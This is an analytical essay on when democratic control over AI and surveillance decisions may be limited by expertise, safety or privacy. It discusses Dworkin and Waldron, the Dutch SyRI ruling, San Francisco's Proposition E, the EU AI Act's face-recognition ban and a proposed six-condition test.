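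Scarry's reply is weaker for dangers that nobody has imagined. Doctors can write instructions for cardiac arrest because they understand it, but no drill can cover an AI system that fails in a wholly new way. Some discretionary power seems necessary for those cases, and Rossiter's conditions are a sensible way to limit it. Both he and Scarry want a free people to set the rules for emergencies in advance, and they disagree mainly about how much of an emergency those rules can cover. Scarry has the better case on model releases, because developers plan them months ahead.

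### Making democratic decisions faster

Kornbluh's proposals would put some of that advance deliberation into law. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad use inside the company. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give technical and security agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a law requiring the biggest AI companies to be able to switch off their strongest models. A developer can switch off only the models on its own servers, so published weights would need rules that apply before release.

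Deadlines are of little use if an agency can miss them without consequences. Kornbluh therefore wants default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, and cites American law on hazardous waste as a precedent. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste before it was buried. If the agency had not set a standard for a type of waste by the final deadline, the law would forbid burying it. Delay normally favours companies that want to go ahead, but this law gave waste companies a reason to help the agency finish its standards.

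The same device could apply to open weights. Parliament might give a regulator nine months to say which tests a model must pass before publication. If the regulator missed the deadline, nobody could publish the weights of a model above a stated level of ability until the tests existed. Further delay by the regulator would then prolong the ban instead of leading to an irreversible release.

Such a rule has drawbacks. People who want a permanent ban could try to obstruct the regulator, and if the regulator missed its deadline, researchers and dissidents could not use a model that would help them. Strict defaults are therefore easiest to justify where publication cannot be undone and the possible harm is very large. For an ordinary chatbot on a company's own servers, parliament could instead allow release unless the regulator objected in time.

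Kornbluh would also let citizens sue to enforce the rules, as American environmental laws do, and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. These powers matter if the national government loses interest in enforcement, since the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Lawsuits can take years, so they are a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. They are better suited to forcing an agency to do what the legislature has already required.

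## The case for rights and privacy as limits on majorities

Better-informed voters would weaken the case for leaving decisions to experts, and a faster legislature would weaken the case for emergency powers. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks that some matters are not the majority's to decide. On that view, the referendum described earlier, in which 80% voted to publish disability claimants' medical records, would be just as wrong if those voters were well informed and sincere.

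### Rights as trumps

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave this view its best-known form in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he called rights "political trumps held by individuals". He argued that the ordinary pursuit of the public good cannot override a right, even when many people would each gain a little. If publishing the medical records saved each of a million taxpayers €5 a year, the total saving of €5 million would still not justify publishing them, on his account. Dworkin allowed exceptions, for instance to prevent a catastrophe or to protect someone else's rights.

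Dworkin also explained how a fair count of votes can treat people unequally. Voters have preferences about their own lives and about what other people deserve. Some residents might support a fraud detector because they want their taxes to go further, and others because they think immigrants should get less help. If contempt for immigrants tips the vote, immigrants lose partly because their neighbours think less of them. He wanted rights to protect people from decisions that were likely to rest on such preferences.

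Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, believes in rights but argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that judges should not have the power to strike down legislation they think violates rights. He assumes a society with working democratic institutions and courts, where most people take rights seriously but disagree about what they require. For example, two people who both value privacy may disagree about whether a benefits office may look at a claimant's water bill. Judges disagree too and settle the matter by voting, so a five-to-four ruling replaces the decision of a majority of the legislature with that of a majority of nine judges.

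According to Hutchinson's summary in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (2008), Waldron thinks it is unclear whether courts or legislatures reach better results, but that the arguments about process overwhelmingly favour legislatures. Citizens choose and dismiss legislators on equal terms but have no such power over judges. When judges overrule a statute, citizens lose part of their equal say, even if the ruling is correct.

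Waldron's argument against the courts rests on assumptions that may not hold for welfare. He worries less about majorities than Dworkin does because the people who outvote a minority are often not the ones who gain at its expense. But most voters in a city never claim benefits, so they can save money by using a harsh fraud detector that will never accuse them. If they also care little about claimants' rights, the city does not fit Waldron's assumptions, and his argument does not apply to it.

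In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) replies to Waldron without claiming that judges understand rights better than legislators. Criminal courts would rather acquit several guilty people than convict an innocent one, and Fallon thinks a legal system may likewise prefer overprotecting rights to underprotecting them. Suppose parliament overlooks 20% of the rights violations in the bills before it, and a court independently overlooks 20% of those that parliament missed. Only 4% of the violations get through. But good laws also fail more often. If each body wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless bills it considers, together they block 19%.

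The argument for an extra veto over laws works only if wrongly blocking a law is less serious than wrongly allowing a right to be violated, but some laws exist to protect rights. In 2011, for example, the US Supreme Court reduced privacy when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers, because it found that the law violated freedom of speech.

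### Rights that democracy depends on

Some defenders of such rights do not see them as limits on democracy. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave most choices about values to elected politicians but should keep the political process open by protecting free speech, the vote, and minorities whom the majority shuts out. Dworkin later went further, arguing that a majority has authority over people only if it treats them as equal members of the community. In his view, a court that correctly strikes down a law breaking that condition takes nothing away from democracy.

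Waldron answers that people also disagree about which rights democracy requires. A court that settles this for them takes that decision away from them, even if it decides correctly. He seems right that this is a loss. But a government that jails its critics cannot defend itself by saying that voters may reverse the policy, because the critics can no longer campaign to reverse it. The case for a limit that majorities cannot remove is therefore strongest when a decision would damage the public's ability to change its mind.

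Privacy protects individuals in ways that have little to do with elections. For example, a man may lose his job if his employer learns that he has been treated for depression. Privacy also protects people's freedom to oppose the government. In 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law, reasoning that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away, which harms both them and a democracy that depends on their participation.

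Face recognition makes this concern more pressing, because software could identify thousands of marchers from a single recording. When San Francisco's legislators regulated surveillance in 2019, they noted that governments had used it to intimidate groups defined by race, religion or "political perspective". This danger was also a reason for the surveillance clause in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Some evidence suggests that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government, although he could not observe why individual readers stayed away.

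This second role explains why a person's consent does not always settle a privacy question. Voters must mark their ballots alone, even if they would gladly show them to everyone. If some voters could prove how they had voted, an employer could demand proof from all its workers. Similarly, a march may lose the 5% of people who have most to fear from the police, even if the other 95% do not mind face recognition.

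### SyRI

From 2014, a Dutch statute allowed public bodies to combine their files to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), could use 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property and housing. Officials replaced names with pseudonyms, linked the files and applied a risk model that gave points for each warning sign. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts examined the person's identifiable data and removed apparent mistakes. They could then issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years and police and prosecutors could ask for it, but the law did not require anyone to tell the person.

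Dutch courts may not review a statute against the national constitution, but they must set aside a statute that conflicts with certain treaties. Civil-society groups and a trade union federation therefore relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only when this is "necessary in a democratic society".

In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted much of the government's case. They gave the legislature some latitude and agreed that there was a pressing need to fight fraud, which cost €153 million in social security and at least half a billion euros in welfare. They also rejected the argument that the law must fail because SyRI had caught so little fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*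 regrets how readily the court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need.

The law failed the test of proportionality, which requires a fair balance between a measure's purpose and its intrusion on private life. A central defect was that the government would not disclose the risk model or its warning signs, because people might adapt their conduct to them. The government told the court that the model was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. People could hardly contest a risk report if they did not know about it or how officials had arrived at it. Nor could anyone check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The judges took this danger seriously because officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

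The court also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each public body checked whether a project needed its own files, but no independent person assessed how intrusive the combined files would be before a project began. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies that had an interest in catching fraud.

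The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding but left in place a more general power to exchange data against fraud. It did not require the government to publish the model, since other safeguards might have made up for the secrecy. Parliament could therefore legislate again, and it later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

Waldron could still object that reasonable people disagree about how much data is too much. But the loss to democracy was small here. Parliament had approved the treaty that the judges applied, and the judges left the policy's aim to parliament. The secrecy they condemned had also prevented voters from judging the system, so privacy and democratic control both required more openness.

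### San Francisco's rule and Proposition E

San Francisco chose to protect privacy through elected politicians rather than judges. In 2019 its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–1 to restrict surveillance by city departments (de Larios-Heiman, *San Francisco Supervisors Vote to Restrict Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). The ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), banned face recognition outright. A department that wanted any other new surveillance technology had to report its likely effects on civil liberties. A committee then drafted a policy for its use and discussed it at a public hearing, and the Board had to approve the policy before the department could buy the technology.

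The city never fully complied. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019, 22 of them owned by the police, still had no approved policy.

In March 2024 the voters loosened the rule. The main terms on surveillance in San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) were:

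- The police may use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy, and may continue afterwards unless the Board rejects the policy.
- The 2019 ordinance no longer covers police drones or the police's public safety cameras.
- Nobody in city government may impose new restrictions on police technology without the Board's approval.
- The police may not use technology to infringe rights protected by the First Amendment, such as free speech, and must delete public footage after 30 days unless a senior officer finds that an investigation needs it.

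The digital-rights group EFF opposed San Francisco's Proposition E and warned, citing the City Attorney, that it would let the police put face recognition on drones and cameras. The measure passed by 120,529 votes to 102,288, or 54.09%, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Axios' *Where San Francisco's most controversial ballot measures stand* (2024) put turnout at 44% with a few thousand votes left to count, so roughly a quarter of registered voters voted for it.

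Under Proposition E, the police may keep using a technology if the Board does nothing, whereas before they had to wait for the Board to act. Someone who cares only about majority rule has little reason to object, since voters changed the rule in a fair election and can change it back. The Board needs eight of its 11 votes to amend the new provisions until the end of 2026, and a simple majority from 1 January 2027.

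People who consider privacy at protests a condition of democracy will worry more. The First Amendment clause formally protects protesters, but the police are the first to judge whether a drone flight respects it, and the Board may not hear about the flight until much later. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* that the city's police commission voted 5–1 in October 2026 for a new drone policy. It would require a warrant before officers deliberately used a drone to look inside a home or an enclosed yard, and it would forbid "general surveillance". The policy still needed the Board's approval.

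### Europe's ban and Italy's exception

The European Union's AI Act sets a limit that no single country's majority can remove. It bans the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts that the European Parliament voted for a total ban in June 2023 but accepted a partial one in negotiations that December.

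The final law lets each member state choose whether to allow three exceptions, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. They let the police search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as trafficking, act against an imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorism, and look for suspects in certain serious crimes. If a state passes no law allowing an exception, the ban applies in full.

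A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, and its decision binds the police, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public part of an EU database. In an emergency they may start at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

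Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out that the ban does not cover identification from earlier recordings, which the Act allows under lighter conditions. The distinction may matter little to a protester who fears that the police will punish her for marching, because they could still identify her from a recording the next morning.

In 2026, Italy tested the exceptions to the EU AI Act's ban on real-time face recognition. When its plans became public in July, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI to track people's daily movements, and called the rule "a clear ban" (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026). Government sources replied that Italy would respect the Act. A few days later, after the opposition had walked out, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved an opinion on the government's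 draft decree. The committee wanted the "competent magistrate" to authorise each real-time use (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). By 1 October, Italy had switched on real-time face recognition, while the EU's rights agency monitored such systems across Europe (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026).

In Italy, "magistrate" can mean a prosecutor or a judge. A prosecutor looking for a suspect is a much weaker check on the police than a judge with no part in the investigation, so the value of the safeguard depends on which of them signs the authorisation.

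Waldron's contrast between judges and citizens does not fit this dispute well. An elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states agreed on the ban, and an elected Italian majority used its exceptions. Both sides can claim democratic support, and they disagree about whether the European or the national public should set the limits of police surveillance.

### When scrutiny would expose personal data

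Protecting privacy can also make democratic control harder. A journalist checking whether the police search licence-plate records for good reasons would want to know whose cars they looked up. But publishing the list would reveal where those people had been, including people who had done nothing wrong. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance avoids this by keeping the specific records a technology collects out of departments' public reports.

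But privacy does not justify every gap in public records. In *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, Bultman (2026) found vague and missing entries in the San Francisco police's drone flight records. The police could usually state the purpose and length of a flight without identifying anyone filmed.

The usual compromise is an audit, in which an independent auditor examines the personal data in private and publishes only general findings. Such audits can answer many factual questions, such as how often officers searched without a recorded reason or how many honest households a fraud detector flagged. An audit could have met part of the Dutch court's objection, because an auditor can test a secret risk model without showing it to potential cheats.

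Some audits need more personal data than the system itself uses. To tell whether a fraud detector flags immigrants more often than other people, an auditor must know who the immigrants are, even if the detector doesn't use that information. The AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if other data is inadequate and they strictly protect the sensitive data.

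Published totals can still reveal information about individuals. If an auditor reports 41 flagged households on an estate in May and 40 in June, and only one family has moved out, the neighbours can guess that this family was flagged. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, reduces this risk by adding a random error to each figure. The error must be large enough that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. For a simple count, a standard method adds an error with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 if ε is 0.5.

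In the invented city, where the detector wrongly flagged 2,940 of 58,800 honest households, an error of that size would not matter. But suppose 40 of those households belong to a small immigrant community and the detector flagged six of them. The true rate is 15%, three times the city's average. With a typical error, the published rate could be between 8% and 22%, and about a quarter of the time it would fall outside that range. The published rates are therefore least accurate for small minorities, whom the audit may most need to protect. The auditor could combine several years of data or give a court the exact figures in confidence.

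Deleting data creates a similar conflict. The 30-day limit on footage in Proposition E protects passers-by, but an auditor who arrives a year later will find most of the footage gone. Keeping everything would be worse for privacy. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that San Francisco's police already keep pictures from nearly 500 licence-plate cameras longer than police in nearby cities do. A better arrangement would be to delete the pictures quickly but keep a log of who searched them and why, along with a small sealed sample for the auditor.

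Even if a perfect audit finds that a detector is right 95% of the time, a household that the detector wrongly accuses still needs to know about the accusation and have a way to challenge it. An auditor also cannot decide whether the city should have a detector at all.

Auditors also depend on others to act on their findings. San Francisco's 2025 audit found that no city body was responsible for monitoring compliance with the surveillance ordinance. In July 2026 the Board was due to consider a bill that would reduce these audits from yearly to every five years, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (2026). Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the ordinance, objected that before the next audit, the city could lawfully erase the data and the deadline for suing could pass.

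## The case for limits that depend on the context

Expertise, safety and privacy are good reasons to limit democratic control over some decisions about AI but not others. Many people therefore think that the public or its representatives should decide by default, and that their control should be limited only in particular settings. Anyone who takes this middle position has to explain how to recognise those settings and who may declare that a decision falls into one.

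### Sorting decisions

Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the situations a model may face between experts and the public, as well as the steps of a moral judgement. Experts would decide how the model should behave in some situations, and the public would decide in the rest. For instance, experts might decide how an assistant answers questions about drug doses, and the public how it answers questions about assisted dying. Steingrüber and Baum think such mixtures may suit at least some uses of AI, but they leave open which matters should go to whom.

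A body's function could help to settle how much democratic control it should be under. Erman (2018), a political theorist, argues that the principles of legitimacy vary with what a body does. People who must obey a law should have an equal say in its aims, whereas an official who applies the law should above all treat like cases alike. For example, a benefits officer would be less legitimate if she polled the neighbours before deciding each claim, because similar claims could then get different decisions.

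Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, apply this way of thinking to AI by distinguishing "authorised" bodies such as parliaments, which citizens empower directly, from "mandated" bodies such as benefits offices, which an authorised body empowers. A mandated body is legitimate only if its powers can be traced back, through each body that granted them, to the people it affects. A benefits office with a proper mandate may use AI to help decide applications, and a parliament could perhaps delegate some power to an AI system. But no AI system could take the parliament's place, because the people who live under a community's rules should choose its aims together.

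One could object that citizens might authorise an AI to decide for them, as they authorise members of parliament. Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes somebody has already set the agenda. The reply seems incomplete, since members of parliament also raise matters nobody mentioned at the election. A better answer may be that a member of parliament is a fellow citizen who lives under the laws she makes and whose seat any other citizen may contest.

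A proposal from American administrative law, the body of rules on how government agencies make decisions, sorts by the kind of decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes three kinds:

- Routine decisions apply settled criteria to many cases, such as whether an applicant's illness meets the legal definition of a disability.
- Technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, combine scientific evidence with judgements about cost.
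- Value-laden trade-offs, such as privacy against security, divide reasonable people even when they agree on the science.

Caputo thinks that AI could greatly improve routine decisions and make the evidence behind technical rules easier to examine, but that value-laden trade-offs need a democratic legitimacy no technical system can supply. For those trade-offs, AI should therefore only clarify the options and show who would win and lose. Otherwise an agency may engage in "values laundering", passing off a choice of values as a neutral calculation.

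These categories overlap. Caputo lists drug approvals as technical rules and the balance between drug safety and patients' access as a value-laden trade-off, but a regulator strikes that balance whenever it approves a drug. Scoring one household's claim for signs of fraud is routine, but choosing the score that triggers an investigation is a value-laden trade-off. The scheme therefore works better for sorting the parts of a decision than for sorting whole decisions. It also depends on legislators to settle value-laden questions. As Caputo acknowledges, Congress often cannot or will not do so, and agencies then settle them without clear authority.

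Following the political theorist Mark Warren, Noorman and Swierstra start instead from the problems a democracy has to solve. A democracy must give the people affected by a decision real power to take part in it, turn their separate wishes into a shared agenda, and be able to carry out what they decide. Voting, deliberation, representation and protest each help with some of these problems and may worsen others, so the best combination varies from place to place.

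One example is a neighbourhood that shares solar power and uses AI to schedule the charging of electric cars. The residents first agree on first come, first served, but later a majority wants doctors to have priority. The residents cannot meet each time someone plugs in a car, so the software has to decide from minute to minute. They keep control if the designers have made the rule easy to change. This approach adapts the form of democratic control to the setting, which often removes the need to limit that control. It helps less when the residents' considered choice would harm someone.

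### Tests for a justified limit

Courts have long judged whether a government may limit a right. In *R v Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court considered a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs was a dealer unless they proved otherwise. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was important but struck the presumption down, because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest an intention to sell it. They required the government to show that a limit on a right serves a pressing purpose, suits that purpose, restricts the right as little as possible and does not do more harm than good.

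Someone who treats democratic control as the default can put a similar burden of proof on whoever wants it to yield. Since the public is giving up control, it also matters who imposed the limit and how the public can get its control back. A justified limit should then meet six conditions:

- It is necessary, because no measure that leaves the public more control would protect the other value about as well.
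- It is proportionate, because the protection is worth the loss of control.
- It has a narrow scope and covers only the decisions that need it.
- An elected body authorised this kind of limit before anyone used it.
- Somebody independent reviews afterwards how the limit worked.
- It has an end date, after which it lapses unless an elected body renews it.

A limit can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A company might impose a sensible and proportionate limit that no one authorised it to impose, and a parliament might authorise one that is far too broad. The last condition also fits some limits badly. Someone who believes that a right to medical privacy bars the majority from publishing patients' records will not accept that the right expires in two years. For such limits, it makes sense to review and renew only the institutions that enforce the right.

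Reviewers often know less about the subject than the people they review. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs? (2025)* describes how American law uses procedure to make up for this. Under "hard look" review, for example, judges check that the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice of pollution limit, rather than working out the right limit themselves. The paper also warns that the benefits of delegation disappear if courts or legislators intervene too much. Procedure can also become a burden. According to Caputo, a recent revision of the American standard for fine particles in the air took three years and drew 700,000 comments, though it changed only one number. A city that applied all six conditions in full to every spreadsheet would get little done, so scrutiny should increase with the amount of control lost.

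### A fraud detector, a dangerous model and an assistant

Suppose a city uses an AI system to detect welfare fraud, and officials want to keep its rules secret. The system looks for 20 warning signs, and cheats could disguise six of them. For example, a man who falsely claims to live with three children could leave the taps running to hide his low water use. The city may need to keep those six signs secret, but it could publish the other 14 without helping anyone cheat.

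Whether secrecy about the six signs is proportionate depends on what the city does for the people it accuses. Suppose publishing the signs would let 90 of the 900 cheats caught at the low threshold escape. Secrecy prevents this but makes it harder for 2,940 honest households to contest an accusation. The city could help them by telling each accused household which facts counted against it, though this would gradually reveal some of the signs. The Dutch system SyRI failed in court partly because it had no such safeguard to make up for its secrecy.

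The council, not the purchasing department, should approve the secrecy and have to renew it every two years. An independent auditor could check the secret signs between renewals, but an audit soon goes out of date if the supplier keeps updating the software. Caputo proposes that American agencies treat a sufficiently large change to an AI system as an amendment to the rule it applies, which would require a new procedure. Similarly, an update that flagged 500 more honest households would go back to the council. None of this justifies letting experts choose the threshold.

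The limit on democratic control takes more care to identify when the issue is the release of a dangerous model. A regulator that stops a company from publishing such a model is exercising democratic control if parliament gave it that task. Democratic control is limited only if the regulator can also block a release that parliament wants. Suppose a government with 55% of the seats wants to publish the weights of a publicly funded model to help the country's firms, but testers find that the model can effectively help someone make a nerve agent. If an earlier law lets the regulator refuse, should its refusal stand?

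Refusing to publish the model's weights meets the condition of necessity, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Firms would lose fairly little, since the government could still offer them access to the model on its own servers. The refusal is also proportionate if the model can help people make nerve agents, though it would not be if the model could only help them write spam. It should cover only this model and this ability, and a court should be able to check the test results.

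An end date normally protects the public from limits that are no longer needed, but if this ban lapsed through neglect, someone could publish the weights and the harm would be permanent. It would be safer for the regulator to repeat its tests after a year and for parliament then to vote on whether to continue the ban. The ban would stay in force until that vote.

A general assistant is harder to judge because it has no single context. The same product explains tax forms, comforts the bereaved and drafts campaign speeches, so limits have to apply to kinds of request rather than to the whole product. There is a good case for having experts decide how the assistant handles requests about nerve agents, since detailed public discussion could spread dangerous knowledge. That reason does not apply to questions about assisted dying. If people can easily choose between differently aligned assistants,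 the public may not need to decide collectively how assistants answer those questions, but that does not mean experts should decide for everyone.

Most AI assistants fail the condition of prior authorisation because companies choose the assistants' values. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that such companies are not "democratic agents", because nobody has authorised them to decide on other people's behalf. Companies can strengthen democratic values by being open about what they do, but even a company that passed on the public's concerns would lack the authority to decide for others.

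A legislature could delegate to an independent body the task of setting an AI assistant's defaults on a short list of contested subjects and reconsidering them with each major version of the model. The Geneva Conventions set a precedent by giving the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law, although no electorate chose its staff. Erman and Furendal note that such mandates typically go to civil-society bodies and not to companies.

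### A numerical illustration

The proportionality condition requires weighing the value of public control against better results. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. Suppose a decision has a right answer, which the public would choose with probability *p* and experts with probability *q*. Let *S* be the benefit of getting it right, and *v* the value of having the public decide, whatever the result.

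If the public decides, the expected value is *pS* + *v*. If experts decide, it is *qS*. The public should therefore decide when

*v* ≥ (*q* − *p*)*S*.

If *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.8 and *S* is 100, *v* must be at least 10. Someone who values democracy only for its results sets *v* at zero and would let these experts decide.

Bias among the experts changes the answer. Steingrüber and Baum note that critics of expert rule must estimate this risk and show that a democratic process would avoid it. Suppose that in a share *b* of cases the experts' background distorts their judgement, and that they are then right only 40% of the time. In all other cases they are right 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

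*q* = 0.8(1 − *b*) + 0.4*b* = 0.8 − 0.4*b*.

If bias distorts one case in ten, *q* falls to 0.76 and *v* needs to reach only 6. If it distorts one case in four, experts are no more accurate than the public, so any positive *v* is enough. Bias among voters, such as indifference to benefit claimants, lowers *p* and so raises the *v* required.

Under the formula, higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving a decision to experts only if *v* grows more slowly than *S*. If *S* rises to 1,000, the public should decide only if *v* is at least 100. But *v* may rise too, because being excluded from a decision about war is a greater loss than being excluded from one about bin collection. If *v* is always a fixed fraction of *S*, the size of the stakes makes no difference, and the public should decide whenever that fraction is at least *q* − *p*.

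The model also omits delegation, which can do better than either option. Suppose *v* is 30, and the public keeps 80% of this value when its parliament instructs the experts and can recall them. A public decision is then worth 70 + 30 = 100, a decision by experts without a mandate is worth 80, and delegation is worth 80 + 24 = 104. Delegation is worth the most even though *v* is three times the 10 at which a public decision equals rule by experts. The result depends on the 80%, which would fall if parliament could not find out what the experts were doing.

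### Whether the value of control has a number

Someone who believes democratic control always takes priority will refuse to put any number on *v*. Others accept that control can be outweighed but deny that it can be measured on the same scale as better results. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can compare very different values without measuring them in a common unit. For example, someone on a diet can choose sensibly between a banana and a doughnut, although no unit measures both nutrition and taste.

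Chang argues that two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose a council cannot say whether it is better to let claimants choose the fraud threshold or to have experts choose it more accurately. If the options were exactly equal, a tiny gain in accuracy, such as one fewer false accusation a year, would make the experts' option better. But such a gain probably would not settle the council's choice. If it would not, the options are not equal, and a more precise estimate of *v* would not remove the difficulty.

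If this is right, the model has a range of values instead of an exact threshold. With the original numbers, perhaps the public should clearly decide when *v* is above 20 and experts when it is below 5, but the calculation doesn't determine who should decide in between. In Chang's view, people facing such a choice can create a reason by committing themselves to one option. Dobbe and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to have this power, and to be able to dissent while developers design, train and deploy the system. This supports the democratic default in close cases, because a commitment on behalf of a community should presumably come from its members. The model remains useful outside the range. If letting experts decide would prevent a thousand deaths and only slightly reduce democratic control, we don't need to know exactly how to weigh one against the other.

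Some decisions, such as how many false accusations to accept for each extra cheat caught, may also have no right answer, which would leave *p* and *q* with nothing to measure. The model would then apply only to the factual parts, such as how many accusations each threshold would produce.

### Who declares the exception

A more political objection is that powerful people can stretch words like "necessary" and "proportionate" to cover whatever they want to do. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. If he was right, a democracy that lets its government declare exceptions has given that government the most important power.

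Companies can also blame a failure on use outside the intended context. Dobbe and colleagues describe a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a high-risk task. This was a relevant point about the test, but if the seller alone defines the intended context, the public has no say in what counts as a failure.

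Flexible standards can still restrain a government when someone else applies them. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain began to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. When the country's highest court reviewed the policy in 2004, eight of the nine judges accepted that there was a public emergency. But the court ruled against the government, mainly because British suspects who could be just as dangerous remained free, which suggested that such detention was not strictly necessary. Parliament replaced the scheme the following year. The judges deferred to the government on whether an emergency existed, which was the vaguest question, but were stricter about how it responded.

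End dates have a mixed record. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of 16 surveillance provisions in America's Patriot Act that it had set to expire. But it did not renew another, which the government had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and that provision lapsed in 2020. An end date gives legislators who are already sceptical of a power an easier way to end it than a repeal, but it cannot make other legislators sceptical.

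A precise rule leaves less room for abuse, but it can become outdated. A ban on publishing any model that solves half of today's hacking tests may be too strict once programmers have fixed the software flaws those tests rely on. Officials would still have discretion under a rule with no exceptions, because they could redefine the forbidden act. An agency that may never conduct "surveillance" can call its work "traffic analysis". The risk of abuse is a decisive objection to letting the same body declare an exception, benefit from it and judge whether it was justified. The objection is weaker when an opposition party can demand the evidence and an independent court can end the exception.

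### Who decides who decides

Somebody must decide whether experts or the public should settle a question. If a council with expert advisers decides this, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest for related questions, somebody has to choose the council's members and voting rule. If another council chooses them, somebody must set up that council too, and so on without end.

In practice, people accept some rule as final. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system rests on an ultimate rule. No higher rule makes it valid, and it exists because officials accept and use it. The founders of the United States broke the existing rules. The Articles of Confederation required all 13 states to agree to any amendment, but the drafters of the new constitution declared in 1787 that nine would be enough to bring it into force. Americans came to accept the constitution,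 which explains why it works as law but does not show that the founding was just, since most of the people who would live under it had no vote on it.

A rule can be stable without being justified. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule "self-stable" if no alternative could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. Suppose that 60 of a council's 100 members want decisions by simple majority and 40 want a two-thirds requirement. If the council starts with simple majority, the alternative gets only 40 votes and fails. If it starts with the two-thirds rule, the alternative gets 60 votes, short of the 67 it needs, and also fails. Both rules are self-stable, so whoever chose the first rule determined which one the council keeps.

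A more promising reply is that an arrangement can gain legitimacy from what people can do afterwards. The process behind the city's first decision about who sets the fraud threshold may not have been fully legitimate. But if any 2,000 residents could force a new vote on that decision, residents would have some control over the arrangement. They could also challenge the figure of 2,000. The regress remains, but it does less harm because no early decision is final.

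Every rival view faces the regress too, because somebody has to decide that experts should rule and which ones, or that democratic control should never yield. The regress therefore gives no reason to prefer those views to context-specific limits.

A related difficulty, which Steingrüber and Baum call the "bootstrapping problem", is that democratic procedures rest on norms that people may reasonably reject. They are meant to justify decisions when people disagree about values, but they assume values such as equality and inclusion. Even people who share those values can disagree about a voting rule. Suppose an assembly of 100 residents ranks three options for the fraud detector:

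| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Low threshold | High threshold | No detector |
| 35 | No detector | High threshold | Low threshold |
| 25 | High threshold | No detector | Low threshold |

Three voting methods that all treat the members equally produce three different policies. If each member has one vote and the largest group wins, the city adopts the low threshold. If the top two options go to a run-off, the option of having no detector beats the low threshold by 60 votes to 40. If the members compare the options in pairs, the high threshold wins, beating the low one by 60 to 40 and no detector by 65 to 35.

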